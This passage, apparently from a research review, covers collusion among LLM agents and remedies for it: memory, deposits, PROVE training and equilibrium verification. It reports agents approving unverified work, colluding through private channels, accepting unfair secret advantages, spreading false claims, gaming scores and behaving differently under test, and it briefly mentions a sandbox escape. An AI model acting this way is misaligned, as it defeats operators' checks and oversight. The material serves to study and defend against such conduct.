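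Replacing one agent can hide the fact that the other still accepts unverified work. After the reward stopped, no pair colluded again, because the newcomer always rejected. But the remaining agent still accepted unverified work in 73 percent of its verdicts with GPT-6-Luna, 99 percent with DeepSeek and 56 percent with Gemini. Telling GPT-6-Luna about its new partner made no difference. When the reward continued, the newcomer soon learned to accept too. Among GPT-6-Luna pairs, collusion returned within five episodes in 15 of 30 runs, while it formed that quickly in only 2 of 15 runs when both agents were new. It also returned in 69 of 90 runs where the newcomer was a different model.

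The simple pricing programs in the previous section could keep prices high only with the partner they had trained with. Cahyono's agents had learned to treat a summary as enough evidence, and they did so with anyone.

The agents kept this belief in their memory. In a small test with five GPT-6-Luna histories, Cahyono stopped the reward and let the agents remember only their last five episodes. Collusion faded as the rewarded episodes dropped out of memory and was gone by the fourth episode. Pairs with a full memory were still colluding in 72 percent of episodes after ten unrewarded ones. When Cahyono took histories from before the collusion, which were mostly rejections, and changed the rule to allow summaries, nearly all the agents accepted at once, so mere repetition doesn't explain why the pairs kept colluding.

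Memory can therefore sustain a behavior after the incentive that started it has changed. An analyst who calculates the agents' current payoffs correctly may still mispredict their behavior if the agents remember a time when the payoffs were different.

These rates may be too high for agents in general, because Cahyono studied only pairs that had colluded within ten episodes. The task also matters. When GPT-6-Luna searched databases instead of checking code, collusion continued in 1 of 25 episodes after a notice that the reward had stopped, and in 12 of 25 when the reward stopped without notice.

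### Are these agents just being sensible?

Accepting the work may simply be good judgment, since the agents face a rule that nobody could satisfy, most of the work is correct, and a reviewer that rejects everything is useless. Cahyono partly agrees, and considers the first acceptances a reasonable adaptation and only their persistence a problem.

The agents also don't behave much like conspirators. In another test with GPT-6-Luna, an auditor asked each agent whether its partner's complete log had arrived, and a truthful "no" took 10 points from the partner. Colluding agents told the truth all 60 times. When a partner admitted that its work might be wrong and asked for approval as a favor, they approved the work in only 2 of 27 cases. "Collusion" usually implies coordination, so the word applies less well to pairs in which an agent relaxes the rule privately. Only 9 of the 45 histories began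 with an explicit agreement.

But the defense assumes that an agent's approval is evidence of good work, and the results from Luo and colleagues suggest otherwise. When the log couldn't fit, their untrained agents accepted 21 of 26 pieces of faulty work (81 percent) and 71 percent of the correct work. The gap between the two rates means little with so few faulty pieces, but there is no sign that the reviewers could tell good work from bad, so the operator could have saved tokens by accepting everything without review.

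Whether to accept everything is also the operator's decision. Suppose the operator gains 1 point from each approval of correct work. If 87 percent of the work is correct, blanket approval is worthwhile only if each faulty piece that gets through loses the operator less than $0.87/0.13 = 6.7$ points. The loss may be below that threshold in a text-based game but above it in a payment system. An operator that writes a strict rule may have the payment system in mind, but the agents' reward doesn't include that information.

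The defense that an agent is only responding to a badly designed game works for its first few acceptances. It is much weaker if the agent keeps accepting after the reward has stopped, since a new agent under the same rule rejects.

### Measuring what the team loses

An auditor doesn't have to settle what the agents were thinking if it can measure the harm they do. Nakamura, Kumar and colleagues (2026), in *COLOSSEUM*, do this in simulated tasks where a formula gives team value for every combination of choices. In one task, agents divide up the repair jobs on a software project. In another, hospital departments schedule patients while a further agent distributes supplies. A group $S$ of two or more agents is collusive to degree $\Delta$ if

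$$F(x^*) - F(\tilde{x}_S, \bar{x}_{-S}) \ge \Delta,$$

where $F$ is team value, $x^*$ is the best joint choice, $\tilde{x}_S$ is what the group chose, and $\bar{x}_{-S}$ is what the other agents choose in a reference run. If the best division of the jobs is worth 24 points and the group's choices bring that down to 19, the group is collusive for any $\Delta$ up to 5.

On its own, this would also flag a group that was merely incompetent. Nakamura and colleagues therefore compare each team with the same team under normal conditions. They also calculate the coalition's advantage, which is the outsiders' average deviation gain minus the members'. If each outsider could gain 4 points by switching to another job and each member only 1, the advantage is 3, because the members have kept the better jobs for themselves.

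A separate language model reads the messages and rates them for collusion from 0 to 5. The two measures can disagree because agents may plan to collude and then fail to do it, which Nakamura and colleagues call "collusion on paper", or they may gain at the others' expense without saying anything suspicious.

In the main experiment, two agents in a team got a private channel, with no suggestion that they should misuse it. The coalition's advantage rose in 11 of 19 models, and the rating of the messages rose by at least one point in 2. When the prompt told the two agents to maximize their joint reward, each of these increases occurred in 15 of the 19 models.

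The figure of 11 is less alarming than it sounds, because any increase counted and about half the models would have shown one by chance. Averaged over all 19 models, the private channel raised the rating of the messages by 0.51 points (95 percent interval 0.35 to 0.71) and the advantage by 0.31 (interval −0.52 to 1.19). It therefore reliably increased talk that looked collusive, but did not reliably increase the advantage. Longer testing of one model, GPT-4.1-mini, did find a gain, but Nakamura and colleagues had picked that model because it scored high the first time. The channel also gave the two agents more room to talk, which could account for part of the effect even without secrecy.

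A group's power depended on which agents were in it. In the hospital, groups that included the agent distributing supplies mostly achieved their goals, while groups of ordinary departments often failed. An operator with a limited monitoring budget should prioritize agents like the supply distributor.

The method needs a known best outcome and a list of suspects. In Shi and colleagues' game, it would also measure a negative loss if $F$ counts right verdicts, because the agents that break the rule score higher than those that obey it. The auditor has to include the value of real checking in $F$ for a lack of checking to appear as a loss.

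Agents may also accept an unfair advantage when offered one. In *Voluntary Collusion with Secret Tools in Competing LLM Agents*, Zeng and Rudzicz (2026) offered twelve models a secret advantage over the other players in a game and openly described it as unfair. Ten models accepted at least 98 percent of the time. Where agents used the advantage, lasting gaps opened between their scores and those of the other players. The two models that refused accepted the same advantage at least some of the time when the offer was worded neutrally. One of them had also turned down fair tools available to every player, so its refusals are weak evidence that it objected to unfairness. A developer who tests a model with an offer labeled "unfair" may therefore learn only how the model reacts to the label.

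### Making the rule possible to follow

The most direct remedy for Shi and colleagues' game is to let the log through. Cahyono did this with pairs of agents that were already colluding, and planted faulty work for one agent to review. GPT-6-Luna and DeepSeek agents accepted none of the 45 faulty pieces each model saw, and Gemini agents accepted 2 of 45. Agents with wiped memories accepted none. The change worked immediately and didn't require catching an offender first.

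Agents may not follow the rule in full even when the log fits. In the version of the game where it does, Luo and colleagues' untrained agents still accepted without the complete log in 47.5 percent of verdicts, often because the other agent hadn't sent it. A possible solution is for the operator's software, rather than the agent, to deliver the log.

Reviewing takes longer, since a reviewer has to read up to 17,000 characters instead of 1,000. Longer messages also give agents more room to make private deals. Sending logs separately would avoid this second problem, because the agents' own messages could stay short. But some rules are impossible for reasons an operator can't fix, for example when the evidence is too long for the reviewer to take in.

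### Training agents to insist on evidence

Luo and colleagues change the agents instead of the game. A natural first idea is to punish reviewers for accepting faulty work, but the punishment has to be very large. For obedience to pay, the penalty $L$ must satisfy

$$10p - (1-p)L < 10(1-p), \quad \text{or} \quad L > \frac{10(2p-1)}{1-p}.$$

The punishment has to be about 57 points when 87 percent of the work is correct and 180 when 95 percent is correct, compared with 10 points for a right verdict. It has to be larger when the agents are better because it is applied less often.

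Their method, PROVE, rewards a verdict according to the evidence behind it:

| | Accept | Reject |
|---|---|---|
| **Log arrived, verdict right** | +1 | +1 |
| **Log arrived, verdict wrong** | −1 | −1 |
| **No log** | −1 | 0 |

An agent that doesn't have the log does better by rejecting, no matter how good the other agent's work usually is. A correct verdict made with the log earns more than refusing to judge, so the agent also has a reason to obtain the log. During training, the agents still see the game's original reward, and only the signal that updates the model is different.

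Luo and colleagues trained Qwen3.6-27B on 192 runs of six episodes each and tested it on new tasks over ten episodes. Without room for the log, both agents accepted in 1 percent of episodes, down from 65 percent. A trained agent paired with an untrained one accepted without the log in 8.5 percent of its verdicts, compared with 72.5 percent for an untrained agent in its place. The feedback was as discouraging as before, and trained agents were told more than three times as often that a rejection was wrong, because they rejected more. They still sometimes wrote notes that relaxed the rule, but after doing so they accepted in the next episode only 9 percent of the time, down from 72 percent.

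After training, the agents still accepted work 92.3 percent of the time once the log arrived, almost the same as before, so they hadn't learned to reject everything. Over both versions of the game, the share of faulty work they rejected rose from 25 to 70.4 percent. They did their own tasks about as well as before, with 86.5 percent correct compared with 87. That result depended on also rewarding each agent for its own task. In a shorter comparison, agents trained without this reward got 80.8 percent of their tasks correct instead of 86.7, and they colluded more.

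When the rule was impossible to follow, the trained agents rejected nearly all the work, although 87 percent of it was correct. Their average score per verdict works out at 1.75 points, down from 6.45. An operator that trains its agents this way has to be sure that its rules are worth following to the letter. The automatic check for the log was also very literal. In the version where logs fit, more than a third of the trained agents' supposed violations came after the other agent had sent the whole log in a slightly different format.

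The method suits rules that software can check, such as accepting code only after its tests pass. It doesn't extend to rules where assessing the evidence requires judgment. It is unknown whether training an agent on one rule makes it follow other rules more faithfully.

### Deposits and informers

A deposit works on the agents' payoffs. In the scheme of Liu, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Breaking the Secret*, every agent pays a deposit $D$ when it joins the team. The first agent to report a collusive deal gets the deposits of the other $n - 1$ participants, provided that the report proves true. If colluding would bring each participant $G$, reporting is better when

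$$(n-1)D > G.$$

Suppose colluding brings each agent 6 points. A deposit above 3 is enough to break up a group of three, but breaking up a pair takes a deposit above 6. To cover the worst case, where two agents take over all the team's tasks, Liu and colleagues recommend a deposit of at least half the total profit from those tasks. Few agents could afford that. The deposit is also larger than necessary, because an agent that reports collusion keeps its ordinary earnings as well.

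Smaller deposits deter collusion better in some models than in others. With a deposit of 1,000, ten times the reward for a task, the collusion rate was zero for Gemini 3.1 Pro and 63 percent for DeepSeek-V3.2. The DeepSeek rate rose to 85 percent when informers weren't anonymous. With no deposit, every model tested colluded every time.

Liu and colleagues also simulated a team of ten agents. When two of them colluded to physically block the others, the share of finished tasks fell from 70.5 to 62.3 percent. The share recovered after one colluder reported the scheme, but that agent was designed to report, so the test doesn't show that agents would do so on their own. In another variant, colluders kept good tasks for themselves by giving way to each other. The team finished slightly more tasks than usual, so an operator who watched only the total would have missed the collusion.

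Good teammates also give way to each other to avoid interfering, so the scheme can expose agents that cooperate honestly to accusation. To discourage false reports, an informer must put up a second deposit, which it loses if the report fails. An agent that falsely accuses three others stands to gain $3D$ or lose $D$, so lying is profitable on average if the chance of being believed is above 1/4. If it accuses nine others, the threshold falls to 1/10. The operator therefore needs a reliable way to verify reports. Liu and colleagues have an honest manager watch whether the accused agents do what the report predicted.

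Colluders can also make side deals, like the bidders who rig a task auction. They might demand deposits from each other and keep the deposit of anyone who reports the collusion. The defense is to hide the informer's identity with cryptography. That may work in a large group, but if only two agents know about a deal, the one that didn't report it knows who did.

Forfeiting a deposit also works only on agents whose choices depend on their balance. Cahyono's 10-point penalty, which was similar to a forfeited deposit, had little effect on pairs that were already colluding, so deposits may be better at preventing collusion than at ending it.

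### Borrowing from competition law

Rewarding informers is an old idea. When the European Commission fined a cartel of truck makers in 2016, one member, MAN, avoided a fine of about 1.2 billion euros because it had revealed the cartel. Idowu, Almasoud and Alfahid (2026) review such measures in *Mapping Human Anti-collusion Mechanisms to Multi-agent AI* and consider what each would look like for AI agents.

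Under leniency, the first member of a colluding group to confess escapes punishment, so every member fears that another will confess first. But this assumes that the members know they are colluding. An agent that believes a summary is enough evidence won't think it has anything to confess. Agents that know they are colluding might take turns colluding and confessing to collect the rewards, which Liu and colleagues prevent by not rewarding reports made after the damage begins. Simply asking may sometimes work as well as offering a reward. Cahyono's GPT-6-Luna agents told the auditor the truth without one, though other models might not.

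Sanctions such as fines and bans have had some success in simulated markets. Idowu and colleagues point out that a developer can escape a ban by slightly changing the agent and deploying it under a new name. Harsh sanctions may also make agents avoid legitimate cooperation that resembles collusion.

Monitoring private messages can work well. Nakamura and colleagues had a language model read the private channel and post any coordination it found on the public board. Among agents told to favor their own group, this cut the coalition's advantage from 3.8 to 0.4. But the monitor had to flag any private agreement about who would take which task, harmful or not, so it would also flag agents that were just avoiding duplicate work.

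A more selective measure is to verify the claims agents make. In a scheduling task, colluders spread the false claim that a colleague was away all week, and 20 percent of the other agents believed it. When every agent could see an official record of that colleague's availability, none of them did. Verification interferes very little with honest agents but works only for facts that somebody records.

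Idowu and colleagues also discuss restricting what agents can send each other, but they warn that this interferes with legitimate work. In Shi and colleagues' game, for example, the limit on messages made honest checking impossible.

Regulators rotate their staff so that inspectors don't become too close to the firms they inspect, and an operator could rotate reviewers or mix different models for the same reason. Cahyono's results suggest that this can backfire if the agents keep their memories, because a colluder could spread the habit to new partners. When a DeepSeek colluder got a new Gemini partner and the reward continued, the Gemini agent accepted unverified work in 68 percent of its verdicts, compared with 44 percent for Gemini agents paired with new DeepSeek agents.

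Once the reward had stopped, wiping both agents' memories ended collusion in every pair, but it also erased whatever they had learned about their work. Cahyono also tried more selective deletions in each of the three models, removing only the agents' past messages, their private notes or the reasons recorded with their verdicts. Collusion continued in eight of the nine cases.

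## Judging a claim that the incentives are sound

Suppose a vendor offers an operator a team of four checkers and calls its incentives sound. Nobody can test that claim as stated, because it leaves out, for example, whether two agents could gain by working together and what the agents remember. A reviewer must first get the vendor to write the claim out in full.

### What the claim has to state

For the checkers, a complete claim might look like this:

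| Part of the claim | Example |
|---|---|
| **Agents** | Four copies of one named model version, with fixed prompts and no memory of earlier tasks |
| **Allowed actions** | Check, skip, report a check that never happened, post on the team's public channel |
| **Largest gain from deviating** | 0.2 points per task |
| **Size of group** | One agent alone, or two acting together |
| **Conditions** | Software plants a fault in one part out of ten, and no agents share a private channel |

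In symbols, let $\sigma$ be the behavior the designer intends. The claim covers groups of up to $k$ agents with a largest gain of $\varepsilon$ if

$$\sum_{i \in S}\left[U_i(\sigma'_S, \sigma_{-S}) - U_i(\sigma)\right] \le \varepsilon$$

for every group $S$ of at most $k$ agents and every joint strategy $\sigma'_S$ that the allowed actions permit. Adding up the members' gains makes sense if they can share them. In the earlier second-price auction with costs of 3, 5 and 9, $\varepsilon$ is 0 for $k = 1$ and 4 for $k = 2$, because the two cheapest agents together can raise the payment from 5 to 9. For $k = 3$ there is no limit unless the operator sets a maximum payment.

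A small $\varepsilon$ doesn't protect the operator by itself. An agent that gains 0.2 points by skipping a check still lowers team value by 6 points, so the reviewer should also ask how much each tolerated deviation would lower it.

The inequality also covers only the equilibrium the designer intends. Novikov distinguishes between judging a mechanism by its best equilibrium for the operator and judging it by its worst. With the earlier bonus, which gives each of the four agents 3 points if they all check, the operator keeps 12 points in the best equilibrium and nothing in the worst. A vendor that quotes only the 12 points assumes the agents will reach the best equilibrium.

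In *When Is Delegated Play Truthful?*, Dube (2026) proposes a certificate of much the same form for AI proxies that act on what their users tell them. The certificate lists the mechanism, the exact version of the proxies, an upper limit on how much any one user can gain by misreporting, a confidence level and the number of samples.

The version being judged has to include any safety rule around the model, as Dube's experiment shows. Language models bid for a client in a first-price auction against a rival whose bid was equally likely to be anywhere between 0 and 300. Software then cut the part of each model's bid above 40 by 60 percent. Without the cut, a client who values the item at 200 does best to report that value honestly and have the model bid 100, as 17 of the 25 models would. The software reduces that bid to 64, and the client's expected gain falls from 33.3 to 29.0. If the client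 instead claims a value of 380, the model bids 190 and the software reduces it to 100, so the client gains 4.3 by exaggerating.

For these 17 models, the possible gain averaged 5.8 over the five values Dube tested, but it comes to 14.4 for a client with a value of 300. A certificate that guarantees a limit for every client has to use the larger number.

A certificate can also become invalid when agents are updated. Dube proves that if an update changes no agent's action by more than $\Delta$, the possible gain rises by at most $2Ln\Delta$, where $n$ is the number of agents and $L$ measures how strongly payoffs respond to actions. With four agents, $L = 1$ and changes of up to 0.01, the gain rises by at most 0.08. An operator can therefore leave a margin for small updates and retest only when their combined effect could exceed it. But applying the bound to a language model requires knowing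 the largest change in its actions over every possible input, and the operator can't apply it at all if the provider updates the model without notice.

### What a reviewer can prove

Engineers can sometimes prove that a program has a property in every possible run. They can't prove that checkers who are free to skip checks will always do them, because in some possible runs all the checkers skip. *Rational verification and checking for Nash and subgame-perfect equilibria in graph games* (2023) describes a weaker requirement, called rational verification, in which the property only has to hold in runs where the agents behave rationally, for instance by playing a Nash equilibrium.

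The method needs a finite-state model of the system and a goal for each agent, such as getting an answer to every request it files. The reviewer then searches for an equilibrium in which the desired property fails. *On the Complexity of Rational Verification* (Gutierrez, Najib and colleagues, 2022) shows that, for one common type of goal, an equilibrium is an endless run in which any agent that misses its goal could not reach it by acting differently, because the other agents could block it. If no such run violates the property, the property holds in every equilibrium.

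When goals are written in linear temporal logic, the usual language for statements about endless runs, the worst-case search time grows roughly like $2^{2^n}$ with the size $n$ of the problem. That is about 4 billion steps for $n = 5$ and more than $10^{308}$ for $n = 10$. Simpler goals make the search much easier. If each agent's only goal is a high long-run average payoff, the memory needed grows no faster than a fixed power of the problem's size. But if agents can't see everything that happens, as is usually the case for language agents, the general problem is undecidable, meaning that no algorithm can answer it in every case.

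Reviewers can still check small protocols, such as the rules by which agents claim jobs from a queue. *Automated Temporal Equilibrium Analysis* (2020) presents EVE, a tool that takes a model of the protocol, the agents' goals and a claim, and checks whether the claim holds in some or every Nash equilibrium. The result covers only the actions in the model, so if the model has no package registry, the result doesn't rule out agents using one as a message board.

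A lighter option is to check messages while the agents work. *Do LLM Agents Negotiate Rationally?* (2026) uses this approach for negotiating agents and omits proofs about all possible runs to gain speed. In the verdict game from the previous section, similar software could block any approval that comes before the complete log, but it could not detect whether the reviewer had read the log.

### Certifying a learned mechanism

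Sometimes the mechanism is a neural network. RegretNet, the best-known example, takes bids and returns winners and payments. Developers train it to raise revenue while keeping regret low, where regret is the most a bidder could gain by misreporting in a single auction. As *Open Problems in Differentiable Social Choice* (2026) explains, honesty requires that no possible misreport benefit a bidder, but training tries only some misreports. It may therefore miss the most profitable one.

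Curry, Goldstein and colleagues (2020), in *Certifying Strategyproof Auction Networks*, replaced the search with a proof. They changed the network so that a standard optimization program could represent it exactly and find the best misreport for a given set of bidders' values. In one version with two bidders and two items, ordinary search found an average gain from misreporting of 0.006, while the proven maximum averaged 0.011. Each proof took about five seconds and covers only one set of values, so a claim about all possible values still relies on sampling. The largest auctions had three bidders and three items. *Extending Myerson's Optimal Auctions to Correlated Bidders via Neural Network Interpolation* (2026) reports that verifying learned auctions of a single item took 21 to 100 minutes.

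For larger auctions, developers still rely on search, and *Bridging the Gap Between Estimated and True Regret* (You, Zhuang and colleagues, 2026) found that the usual search settings are far too weak. For one published model, in an auction with three bidders and ten items, a search with the developers' own settings found a regret of 0.005, while one with another team's settings found 0.144. For a second model, in an auction with five bidders, a three-hour search found a regret of 0.00015 and a 217-hour search found 0.00524, 35 times as much.

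You et al. also offer a quick check, which is to test only the misreports that change a single bid. With 1,000 possible bids for each of ten items, a bidder has $10^{30}$ possible misreports, but only 10,000 of this kind. The bidder's gain from the most profitable of those 10,000 is a lower bound on the true regret. If a developer reports a smaller regret, their search missed a more profitable misreport.

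*Statistically Truthful Auctions via Acceptance Rule* (2024) trains a second model to predict regret, so that the designer can limit maximum regret to a chosen level with a statistical guarantee. This method still depends on measuring regret well.

### Searching for a profitable deviation

A team of large language models is far too big for these proofs, so the reviewer must search for deviations by experiment. The basic test is to hold all the agents but one fixed, then train or prompt that one to earn as much as it can. *Mean-Field Diffuser* (2026) does this carefully for simulated agents. It produces three deviating agents by three different methods, with 50,000 practice runs, and measures the best of them over 1,000 further runs. The measured gain is only a lower bound, since a better deviator might gain more. For the checkers, a gain of 0.3 points would refute the claimed limit of 0.2,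 but a gain of only 0.1 would not confirm it.

Wang, Politi and colleagues (2026) ran a search of this kind on language models in *Profit is the Red Team*. In one game, two players bargain over 100 points and each has costs of 30, so an agreement leaves 40 points to share. The first player's model and prompt stayed fixed, while a program repeatedly rewrote the second player's prompt and kept the versions that earned the most. The second player averaged 20 to 22 points against each of six models before the search, and 39 to 65 afterward. Since there were only 40 points to share, five of the six fixed models lost points on average, and the sixth, GPT-5.2, kept at most about 1. All six would have looked like competent bargainers in an ordinary test before the search.

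The attackers learned to make deceptive commitments even though the search's only feedback was profit. Most of these attacks failed after Wang and colleagues added short rules based on them to the fixed player's prompt. A reviewer should run the search again after such a repair, because a real opponent would adapt to the new rules. It also helps to plant a known loophole and see whether the search finds it. The reviewer also has to check how the agents earned their scores, because Malenfant's agents got perfect scores by bypassing the mechanism.

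The next step after testing single agents is to test groups. *The Deterministic Horizon* (2026) points out that ruling out deviations by groups takes more computation. Ten agents form 45 pairs and $2^{10} - 10 - 1 = 1{,}013$ groups of two or more. If training the deviators took 150,000 practice runs per group, testing every group would take about 152 million runs.

The reviewer can reduce this number. If the ten agents are interchangeable, only the size of the group matters, which leaves nine cases. If the agents have different roles or memories, the reviewer can start with groups that include a powerful member, such as the agent that distributed supplies in the simulated hospital. Where a formula gives the team value, as in the tasks Nakamura and colleagues used, the reviewer can also calculate what would have happened if a group had chosen differently, without running the agents again.

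### What a clean record is worth

Searching for deviations tests how much an agent could gain, but not how often agents fail when nobody is trying to make them fail. Suppose the vendor reports 300 independent runs without a failure. If the true failure rate is $p$, the chance of seeing no failures is $(1-p)^{300}$, which falls to 5 percent when $p$ is about 1 percent. So at 95 percent confidence, the failure rate could still be as high as about 1 percent, or 100 failures in 10,000 interactions. *Systematic reviews of adverse effects*, a guide for medical researchers, gives a shortcut for this upper limit, which is about $3/n$ after $n$ trials without an event.

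The guide also advises asking how thoroughly the researchers looked. If the vendor's test catches only half of all failures, the limit doubles to 2 percent. This is a concern when a language model does the judging. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) found that when two models both got a question wrong on one benchmark, they gave the same wrong answer 60 percent of the time, compared with 33 percent by chance. More accurate models gave the same wrong answer even more often. Models used as judges overrated models less accurate than themselves, especially ones from the same company. The reviewer can measure what a judge misses by giving it transcripts with known failures.

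To be 95 percent confident that none of the 1,013 groups fails more than 1 percent of the time, a tester needs about 987 runs without a failure for each group, or about a million in total. These figures include a simple correction for testing so many groups.

All these figures assume that the runs are independent. Agents that share a model often fail together, as Begin, Gho and colleagues (2026), in *Preference Optimization Drives Monoculture in LLM Prediction Markets*, found when copies of a small model bet on the answers to factual questions. The correlation $\rho$ between two copies' errors was 0.70. The number of independent agents that $N$ such copies are worth is

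$$N_{\text{eff}} = \frac{N}{1 + (N-1)\rho},$$

or about 1.4 for ten copies. Adding more copies barely helps, because the number can never exceed $1/0.7$. Between models from different families, the correlation was 0.40, which makes ten agents worth about 2.2.

The same formula can be used to estimate roughly how shared memory affects a test. Suppose the 300 runs came in 30 batches of ten, each batch shared a memory, and failures within a batch had a correlation of 0.70. The runs would provide about as much information as 41 independent ones, so the upper limit would be about 7 percent instead of 1 percent. A reviewer would have to measure the correlation for the failure in question, since 0.70 comes from factual questions. But tests commonly use runs that aren't independent. Cahyono's 1,325 runs on colluding pairs, for example, branched from only 45 histories.

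*The Subjectivity of Monoculture* (2026) objects that correlations like these depend on what "independent" means. Two models that both pass easy questions and fail hard ones will agree more often than chance predicts, even if they have nothing else in common, so not every shared error should be blamed on shared training. The vendor's 300 runs are still inadequate, because ten runs of the same hard task reveal little about other tasks. The tests need many different tasks. If the deployed agents keep their memories, the tests also need many separate histories, each long enough for habits to form.

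### What the benchmarks measure

Tewolde, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *CoopEval*, compared several mechanisms on the same agents. They told six models to maximize their own points in four games where selfish play leaves everyone worse off, including the prisoner's dilemma and a public goods game. In one version, the same agents played each other repeatedly. In another, partners changed every round, but each agent could see its new partner's record. Agents could also hand their decision to a mediator with a published plan, or sign a contract that moved points between them. In the table, 0 is the payoff when everyone acts selfishly and 1 is the payoff when everyone cooperates:

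| Mechanism | Average over all match-ups | After selection |
|---|---|---|
| **None** | 0.07 | 0.02 |
| **Reputation, with partners' histories too** | 0.23 | not calculated |
| **Reputation, partner's record only** | 0.32 | not calculated |
| **Repeated play** | 0.59 | 0.99 |
| **Mediator** | 0.70 | 1.00 |
| **Contract** | 0.80 | 1.00 |

Tewolde and colleagues prove that repeated play, the fuller form of reputation, mediators and contracts can all support full cooperation in equilibrium, but everyone acting selfishly also remains an equilibrium under each. In practice, the four mechanisms' scores ranged from 0.23 to 0.80. A proof that a good equilibrium exists is therefore a poor guide to how well a mechanism will work. The models also didn't always respond to incentives as theory predicts. With reputation, they cooperated more when another round was less likely, even though they then had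 less to gain from a good record.

The last column comes from a calculation in which users gradually switch to whichever of the six models scores best, so it is weaker evidence than it appears that the mechanisms withstand selfish pressure. None of the models searched for a way to exploit a contract or a mediator, whereas Wang and colleagues' attackers searched for exploits in bargaining. Tewolde and colleagues leave tests with specially trained agents to future work. They also ran each combination of models, game and mechanism only three times, and recommend relying on the combined results. By the failure-rate calculation above, three runs without a failure are consistent with a failure rate of up to 63 percent.

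A group of agents can also have a good average payoff while one member exploits the rest, so a reviewer needs each agent's payoff. *When Agents Lie* (2026) put three models in groups of five for ten rounds of simple games with public announcements. Models from different providers interpreted the announcements differently, so some earned more than others from the start, and the gap didn't close. The paper warns against using its deception rates as estimates for deployed systems.

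### From small games to deployment

Schmidt Sciences argues that a lack of realistic, reproducible testbeds is holding back research on agents that work for different people. It wants sandboxes, which are closed environments where many advanced agents interact for long periods with real tools, memories, budgets and ways to communicate. Small games such as the prisoner's dilemma, which has only two actions, can't provide these conditions. It also wants researchers to establish when sandbox results apply to deployed agents.

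Perrault and Wilder are more doubtful that results from one setting can predict much about behavior in another, because wording alone could change what models did in their simulation. They see the simulation mainly as a way to develop better experiments. More realism wouldn't solve this problem by itself. If agents in a sandbox cooperate, the researcher still has to vary their rewards and information to find out why, and therefore whether they would continue to cooperate if conditions changed.

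This criticism is strongest against general claims about a model. A reviewer judging one system can build the sandbox from that system's own prompts, tools, memory and reward rules, which removes many of the differences that worry Perrault and Wilder but makes the sandbox expensive to run. Schmidt Sciences suggests using smaller models trained to imitate the large ones, but a model that imitates accurately on ordinary tasks may not find the same loopholes.

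Even in a faithful copy, agents may behave better when they recognize a test. Nakamura and colleagues tried to make this less likely in their collusion experiments but did not measure whether it happened. A sandbox can also fail to contain the agents, as OpenAI's test environments did before the Hugging Face break-in.

The operator can compare the sandbox with the live system by planting the same kinds of faults in both. Suppose the checkers miss 2 percent of planted faults in the sandbox and 10 percent in the live system, over enough tasks to rule out chance. Then some condition differs between the two, and the vendor's claim doesn't cover the live system until somebody identifies that condition.
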